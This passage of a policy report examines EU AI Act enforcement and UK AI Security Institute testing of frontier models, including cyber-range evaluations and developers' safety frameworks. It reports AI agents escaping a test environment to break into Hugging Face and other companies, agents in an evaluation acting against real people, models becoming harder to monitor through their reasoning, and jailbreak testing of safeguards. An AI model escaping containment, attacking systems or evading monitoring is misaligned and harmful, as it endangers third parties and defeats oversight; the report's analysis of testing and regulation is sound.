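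The questions about security followed two incidents that became public in July. Both involved AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents running on two models from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, another American developer, then disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both developers had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

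By November the Commission was less satisfied with the information it had. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies did report incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

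The new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This could undermine much of what the Code requires, because developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. If that reasoning becomes less informative, developers and external evaluators will both miss more misbehaviour.

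Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies. But Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports no fine, model evaluation or finding of non-compliance, but it describes an open letter urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines.

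### Do the rules cover a model that escapes from a test?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic would face a legal difficulty, because the model duties depend on placing a model on the EU market and the incidents happened during the developers' own tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing.

A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they start to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

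The official's argument looks weak if the developer has not yet supplied the model to anyone outside the company. The Commission has a better case if the developer was already selling the model in Europe or preparing to, because under the Commission's guidelines, developers should manage risks from the start of the main training run. The Commission could then argue that poor containment during tests shows that the developer was not managing the model's risks.

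The Code of Practice gives the Commission limited help. Both companies signed it, and its rules on reporting incidents apply throughout a model's life. But the Code is voluntary and fines are for breaches of the Act, so the Commission would still have to show that the Act itself covers what happened. If the Court of Justice ruled for the companies, the EU could require careful work before release but could do little about dangerous models that developers use only in their own laboratories.

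### Staff and expertise

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 38 of them worked in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The numbers had barely changed since *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) counted 40 people working on AI safety, before the AI Act enforcement powers took effect. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the new enforcement tasks, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

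That is enough people to read reports and ask good questions, but probably not enough to test every important model. The Code's guideline is at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so thoroughly checking one model for the four specified risks could occupy a good part of the safety team for a month. Several companies each release new models every few months. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should therefore concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

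The AI Office can draw on outside help. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one contract for evaluating agents, according to the Commission's help site. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model directly and choose other experts through an open call or a contract.

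The Commission could struggle to find experts who are both skilled and independent, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that build them. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. The developer under evaluation can also object to the experts the Commission picks.

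The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how EU officials in May 2026 still depended on developers to volunteer access. Officials can now demand it. Whether they do matters a great deal, because a company's written answers can contain only what it knows and chooses to say. The open letter in Uuk's newsletter complains that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as the computation used in training.

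Insiders may fill some of the gaps. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with developers to report possible violations, and another for companies that build products on the developers' models. An engineer who reported that a company had skipped a test could save officials weeks of work.

### Political will

The EU's latest changes to the AI Act give mixed signals about its willingness to enforce the law. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover sensitive uses such as recruitment. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies could reasonably conclude that the EU gives way when a deadline approaches. But the Omnibus left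 the frontier duties in place, and the EU began enforcing them on schedule. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

US threats have given the Commission a reason to hold back on enforcement. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Most of the developers that the AI Office might fine are also American, and a trade dispute could cost European exporters far more than the Commission would collect in fines.

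The same episode shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company despite such threats, but it is only indirect evidence about AI. The Commission has enforced competition law for decades, whereas no court has yet ruled on what the AI Act requires of a frontier developer. Officials may want a very strong first case, because losing it would encourage other developers to resist.

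Critics of this caution worry about the precedent it sets. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, expected the first three to six months, ending in early February 2027 at the latest, to set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence.

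The lack of a fine after four months is little evidence of weak enforcement, because the procedure is slow and the law is new. The apparent absence of a model evaluation is harder to excuse. The Commission can start one without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, on the ground that it lacks the information to judge compliance. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission lacked an overall picture of the incidents. The Commission may still have been waiting for answers to its latest questions, or it may have begun an evaluation without announcing it.

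The politics may also be changing. The Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely. The Commission could become firmer in response, or it could avoid a quarrel while it seeks American support. Virkkunen also noted that several American states were investigating the incidents, which makes it harder to present European questions as an attack on American business.

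A settlement seems the most likely next step, with a developer promising specific changes and the Commission making those promises binding. Both sides would avoid a long court case over the Act's reach, and the Commission could show a result without imposing a fine that Trump might answer with tariffs.

### Why enforcement matters outside Europe

The power to punish companies is part of the regulatory capacity that Bradford considers necessary for rules to spread through the market. A developer that expects no penalty has little reason to change its model, in the EU or elsewhere, and can send the EU a well-written report instead. The chance of a fine matters as much as its size. A company with Alphabet's turnover that saw a one in a hundred chance of the maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would face an expected cost of about €90 million. If it saw no chance of a fine, raising the maximum to 30%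 would make no difference.

Other governments also learn from enforcement. Legislators in Brazil or Japan considering similar duties will want to know whether officials can check a developer's claims, how much a proper evaluation costs and whether courts accept the results. So far the EU has detailed rules but has not completed an enforcement case.

Ordering a developer to withdraw a model from Europe would be the Commission's harshest measure, but it may do the least for European influence, because the developer could go on selling the model unchanged everywhere else. An order to retrain the model, or to isolate it better during tests, would be much harder to confine to one market. If OpenAI agreed with the Commission to contain its test agents more securely, customers and bystanders in other countries would benefit as much as Europeans.

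## How does the UK shape frontier AI testing without a frontier AI law?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, although, unlike the European Commission, it cannot order developers to give its evaluators access to their models. It relies on promises developers made at international summits and on its skill at testing, which gives developers a reason to keep those promises.

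### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the same month. At the summit, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

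The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed promises. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and which severe risks it would consider intolerable. It would continue developing or releasing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below its thresholds. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, in the extreme case it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

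The companies set these thresholds themselves. The UK government said the companies would take advice from trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate". For OpenAI and xAI, the home government is that of the US, so this clause gave the UK no particular say over the most important American models.

The EU's Code of Practice, which came 14 months after the Seoul text, contains similar requirements. The Seoul text may have helped turn company practice into something the EU could demand. But some developers already had such frameworks, as the British announcement implied, so the idea did not start with the UK or the EU. The clearest British contribution was getting companies from Asia and the Middle East to make the same promises as the American companies, though there is no penalty for breaking them.

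### From safety to security

AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists would study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and that their job was not to examine freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. A written statement to the UK Parliament added cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse to the list of risks. It also named the institute's partners in defence and intelligence, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

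AISI has continued to work on loss of control since its name changed. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. Burnham told MPs the next day that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI has also run large experiments on how models persuade people. Its research therefore overlaps with all four risks that every signatory to the EU's Code must examine.

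AISI is a government directorate, not a regulator, and it is well funded for its field. The Associated Press puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, well over twice the size of the EU AI Office's safety team.

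### How AISI tests a model

AISI must first agree with a developer on what it may test and on what terms. For example, it has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do, but a court would not normally enforce it.

The developer then gives AISI access to a model, ideally before release. AISI may need a version with the safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do. AISI began testing models' cybersecurity skills in 2023 by questioning them in a chat. It then added "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden flag. More recently, it has built practice networks, known as cyber ranges.

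To test safeguards, AISI's staff instead leave the protections on and try to defeat them, preferably with a "universal jailbreak", a general method that gets around a model's safety rules. The time this takes is a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are.

AISI privately shares its findings with developers so they can fix weaknesses before launch, and it sometimes publishes results later. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published its cyber results on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model to the public, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

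Tests can themselves cause harm, and a government tester can evidently make the same kind of mistake as the developers it examines. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs they used it for things outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Around 1 October it resumed most evaluations after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designs its tests.

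### Inspect

AISI's most portable product is Inspect, a free, open-source framework for building and running evaluations. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the procedure and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the model and records each attempt. Another team can then run the same evaluation on a different model without rewriting it, or check the records for scoring mistakes.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard if the British government keeps funding it.

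Inspect gives the UK real but fairly shallow influence on test practice. Two institutes that use it can still choose different tasks, give the model different tools and disagree about which scores indicate danger. Sharing the software makes it easier for them to compare or copy each other's tests, and therefore to agree, but it provides no standard for when a developer should hold back a model.

### The Mythos Preview evaluation

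Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's test of the model shows what AISI's evaluations can and cannot establish. The main part of the test used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. It gave the model network access, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

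Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts with the same token limit. Some older models had fewer attempts at that limit, or a limit of only 10 million tokens, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

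The three complete runs account for most of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The complete runs contributed 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. Its failed runs therefore got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6 did. But for an attacker who can try again, an occasional complete success matters more than the average.

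Ten attempts is also a small sample. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The result is good evidence that the model could complete the attack, but a poor estimate of how often it would.

AISI also ran capture-the-flag challenges, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

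AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

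### How quickly models outgrow the tests

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, chance could easily account for the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and AISI now had no unsolved ranges left.

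AISI responded by building harder cybersecurity tests. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI spent five months designing and building the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected it to last much longer.

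| Range | Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
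| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Every completed run |

The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. This was presumably one of its faster runs, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

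AISI called these results a floor for what the models can do, since more money, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. But the test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

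AISI could replace its outdated ranges without asking Parliament. This flexibility helps anyone who relies on its methods, but it also means that other governments that copy an AISI test need to keep updating it.

### Findings across many models

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the main findings and promised that the report would become a regular publication:

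- **Cybersecurity:** models succeeded at about 50% of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. The length of some cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.
- **Software:** they completed hour-long programming tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% two years earlier.
- **Biology and chemistry:** they outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped non-experts do laboratory work that had been beyond them.
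- **Safeguards:** the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested.

The government stressed that these were results from controlled tests, not predictions or estimates of real-world danger. Some of the results were soon out of date. As of December 2025, no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but eight months later AISI reported that agents in its own evaluation had acted against real people.

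The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also study models without an agreement with the developer, if the weights are public. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A safeguard that AISI persuades an American developer to add may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only about half a year.

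### Do developers act on what AISI finds?

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a government minister said that AISI's findings were helping to strengthen safeguards, including protections against cyber risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Neither statement specifies which models the findings concerned or what the developers changed.

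Developers' own accounts are better evidence, because a company has little reason to credit a government with finding its mistakes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported fixing weaknesses in their safeguards after AISI found ways around them. Such fixes are hard to confine to one country, so they can also protect people outside Britain.

AISI's influence on decisions to release models is much harder to establish. OpenAI said that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that customers who wanted wider access had to pass extra checks, but it did not say that AISI's results led to either measure. AISI had tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, so the public version would have been more restricted whatever the results were.

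The case of Mythos Preview is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release, but announced it before AISI published its evaluation. The published results therefore cannot have affected the announcement, although AISI may have given Anthropic its findings earlier.

### The argument over legal powers

Those who want to keep testing voluntary argue that it is fast and that developers are more open with a body that cannot punish them. A company that tells AISI about a weakness gets help fixing it, while telling the EU's AI Office may give officials evidence for a fine. AISI has also attracted skilled technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and some of them might be less keen to work for a regulator.

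In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan used a historical example to argue for building expertise. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. He is right that a law can be useless without competent officials. But unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no law to enforce.

AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees, which is the most obvious objection to the voluntary system. AISI struggled to get access in early 2024, and it lost access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked developers to withhold them. The system also works less well for the developers that most need testing, because a careless company, or one with something to hide, can decline to take part.

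AISI also has no legal right to publish what it learns in confidence, and it needs the developer's goodwill for the next test, which could make it reluctant to embarrass a company. Its report on the two Astra models is some evidence of independence, because it included alarming results about a model that OpenAI had just started selling. But a developer may not mind the world learning how capable its model is. Poor safeguards are more embarrassing, and when the government summarised the Trends Report, it said that protection varied between companies but did not name those with weaker protection.

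Finally, AISI cannot stop a release. Tech.eu reported that Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. In Britain this is only advice, but in the EU the Commission could make it an order backed by a fine.

Britain could give AISI a right of access and still let it choose its own tests. This right would help most with developers that want British customers but would rather avoid scrutiny. It would do little about open-weight models from abroad, and it might make developers more guarded about what they tell AISI.

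Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different way to make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They want AISI to help set requirements for private testing firms, especially those that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK's national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. AISI's methods could then spread through contracts even if developers stopped sharing unreleased models. Ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit, which is limited to security research.

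### Proposals for a law

Keir Starmer's government promised comprehensive AI legislation but never introduced any, and Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026, has not introduced any either. When peers asked about AI legislation that month, a minister pointed to AISI and to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Pressure for a law grew after the summer's incidents with AI agents. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes the committee's concern about the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Those threats extend well beyond frontier models, so the bill the committee wants might resemble the EU's whole AI Act more than just its chapter on general-purpose models.

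In his October speech, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The legislation it was then considering was narrower than the committee's proposal. Tech.eu reported that ministers were exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks.

That bill regulates organisations likely to be attacked, not the developers of the AI models that might carry out the attacks. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires all these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an AI-assisted attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should also cover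 government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Some members of both Houses tried to add a "kill switch" to the same bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Peers proposed similar powers over data centres and AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life.

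The government rejected the idea of a shutdown power. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere, according to a separate analysis on Mondaq. The government is right about models that run abroad, but its answer does not address dangerous systems running in British data centres, which a shutdown power could still stop.

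On 8 September 2026, Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence, and have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could help someone build it. It defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or sideline the human authorities responsible.

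This definition is closer to the danger itself than the EU's compute threshold, but it would be much harder to apply. A developer could not know in advance whether a model could sideline a government, and testing for that would be difficult and possibly dangerous. If Parliament ever passed such a ban, ministers would need AISI or a similar body to decide which systems it covered.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government left room for narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without the government's support. The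 measures Burnham announced on 30 November included neither a ban on superintelligence nor a bill on frontier models.

Burnham instead asked developers to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, which he hopes to conclude at a summit in Manchester that November. One of his four aims is for independent experts to be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. The next King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws, is due in late 2027 at the earliest. Britain may therefore ask the rest of the G20 to accept independent checks on developers before its own law requires any.

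## Do developers apply EU and UK requirements outside Europe?

Two 2022 analyses of the draft AI Act predicted how far companies would apply its rules in other markets. The European Commission's original proposal contained no requirements for general-purpose models, and EU governments were still negotiating over whether to add some. The analyses' reasoning is therefore more useful here than their forecasts.

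### What researchers expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. The EU market is large, multinational companies already serve it, and few of them would give it up. AI products also cost a lot to develop but little to supply to each additional customer. They therefore expected companies to apply new work on risk management, documentation and cybersecurity worldwide, because much of the expense is in setting it up. They also thought companies could coordinate more easily in markets with a few large competitors. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech globally.

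They were less certain about foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Under one version of the draft, a developer could have avoided the duties by excluding high-risk uses such as recruitment. OpenAI already barred customers from using GPT-3, an early language model, to help decide who got a job or a loan. Under the final Act, frontier developers cannot avoid their duties this way, because the duties depend on what the model can do and how much computation went into it, not on what customers use it for.

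Alex Engler expected a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He distinguished international platforms from software that a company builds separately for each customer or place. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users, so it would be hard to change them for Europe alone. But a company that builds tools to screen job applications can follow the Act for its European clients and ignore it for the rest. Manufacturers save money by running one production line for all markets, but Engler argued that code is "far more flexible than a 'conveyor belt'".

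A developer trains one frontier model for the whole world but delivers it through software that can work differently in each country. Whether an EU rule affects people elsewhere therefore depends on whether it applies to training or to delivery.

### Which parts of the work can differ by country

Training requirements are the hardest to confine to Europe. If the EU required developers to remove certain biological data before the main training run, they would probably not train a second frontier model just to keep that data in for Americans. But the Code of Practice largely lets developers choose their safety measures, and they can often choose one applied after the main training run. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that confining a requirement to Europe would be much cheaper if a company could meet it through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Even then, the developer would have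 to test and maintain two versions.

Developers that sell the same model everywhere evaluate it once, and they cannot easily ignore the results in other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that a company that discovered a fault while complying with EU rules might feel compelled to fix it worldwide, because an American court could conclude that the company knew about the danger. They added that fear of such lawsuits could push a company to separate its European product and risk team from the rest. Such a separation would hardly work for a frontier developer whose European and American customers use the same weights. The developer would also find it hard to protect those weights only in Europe.

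Developers can easily adapt a written framework for each jurisdiction, but if the versions differed in substance, staff would have to follow several procedures for one model. Developers can more easily keep their reports to the AI Office separate. These reports are mostly confidential, so customers and governments outside Europe gain little from them directly.

Safeguards in the finished product seem easy to limit to Europe. A developer can check a customer's internet address and switch on a filter only for Europeans, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected such checks to be cheap. Running costs also affect the choice, because an automatic filter costs little more for the whole world than for Europe, while human reviewers cost more as the number of customers grows. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators.

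For the gravest risks, though, such as weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards that apply only in Europe are technically possible but would leave Europe exposed. An attacker could connect from another country, and a pathogen released in Asia or America could still reach Europe. A developer that blocked help with pathogens only for European users would therefore struggle to convince the AI Office that it had made the risk to Europe acceptable.

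Release dates and individual product features are the easiest things to vary between regions. Suppose a new model earns its developer €50 million a week, including €10 million from the EU. The evaluations the EU requires cost €5 million and take three weeks longer than the developer planned. The developer also needs people to review suspicious requests, which would cost €1 million a month for European customers or €5 million a month for all customers.

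| Cost (invented figures) | Applied in the EU only | Applied worldwide | Saved by limiting it to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | €5 million | €5 million | Nothing |
| Three-week delay in sales | €30 million | €150 million | €120 million |
| Human reviewers, per month | €1 million | €5 million | €4 million |

The developer has no financial reason to ignore the evaluation results in the product it sells elsewhere, but it has a strong reason to launch outside the EU first. People elsewhere would then use the model for three weeks before benefiting from the European tests, which may be too late if the tests reveal a serious danger. A developer that had already planned equally long tests would face no extra delay, so the effect depends on how far EU rules go beyond the developer's normal practice.

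### Who signed the Code

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could encourage the kind of coordination that Siegmann and Anderljung described.

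Meta refused to sign eight days after the Code came out. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). The Code does go into more detail than the Act, which does not specify how many weeks an evaluation should last or how many samples of a model's answers a developer should send to officials. But the Act still applies to Meta. Its refusal shows that it did not want to comply by following the Code, but does not show how much it tests its models.

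Signing the EU code of practice is only weak evidence of a de facto effect, because a company can sign without promising anything to customers in Japan or the United States. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which are reasons to comply in Europe. The signatures do show that most leading American developers preferred to accept the rules rather than leave the European market, and the de facto effect could not begin if they had left.

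Data on companies in general has a similar weakness. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures by 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, so many of these companies may be preparing to comply with a law that binds them. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, presented them as having no legal obligation to follow it.

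The percentage also makes the effect look larger than it is. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. That means about 205 companies cited it, and roughly 96 of them, or 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU. The foundation measured what companies wrote, and a company can cite a law without changing any product.

### What changed in the developers' frameworks

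Developers' published safety frameworks are better evidence, because they apply to specific models and have dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the frameworks of five American developers with the Code. Only two of the five versions it used came out long enough after the final Code to take much account of it.

| Developer | Framework | Date | Compared with the final Code of 10 July 2025 |
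|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 12 weeks before |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 8 weeks before |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | 4 days after |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks after |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Almost 11 weeks after |

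Drafts of the Code were public before any of these dates, so the earlier versions could also reflect some European influence. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must examine, to the dangers it tracks. The timing is consistent with European influence, but Google DeepMind could also have added it because models were becoming more persuasive.

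OpenAI offers a clearer case. Critics cited in Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* say the company dropped manipulation from the categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers manipulation. OpenAI explains in it that it wrote the document to meet both the EU's Code and California's law on frontier models.

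OpenAI's wording helps to separate the influence of the Code from that of the Californian law. Its definition of loss of control includes being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which closely follows the Code. It also includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which comes from the Californian law. That law has no equivalent category for manipulation, and OpenAI had recently dropped the subject from its own policy, so the Code is the most likely reason for its return.

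Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law. Its summary of the framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation, which only the EU requires developers to examine.

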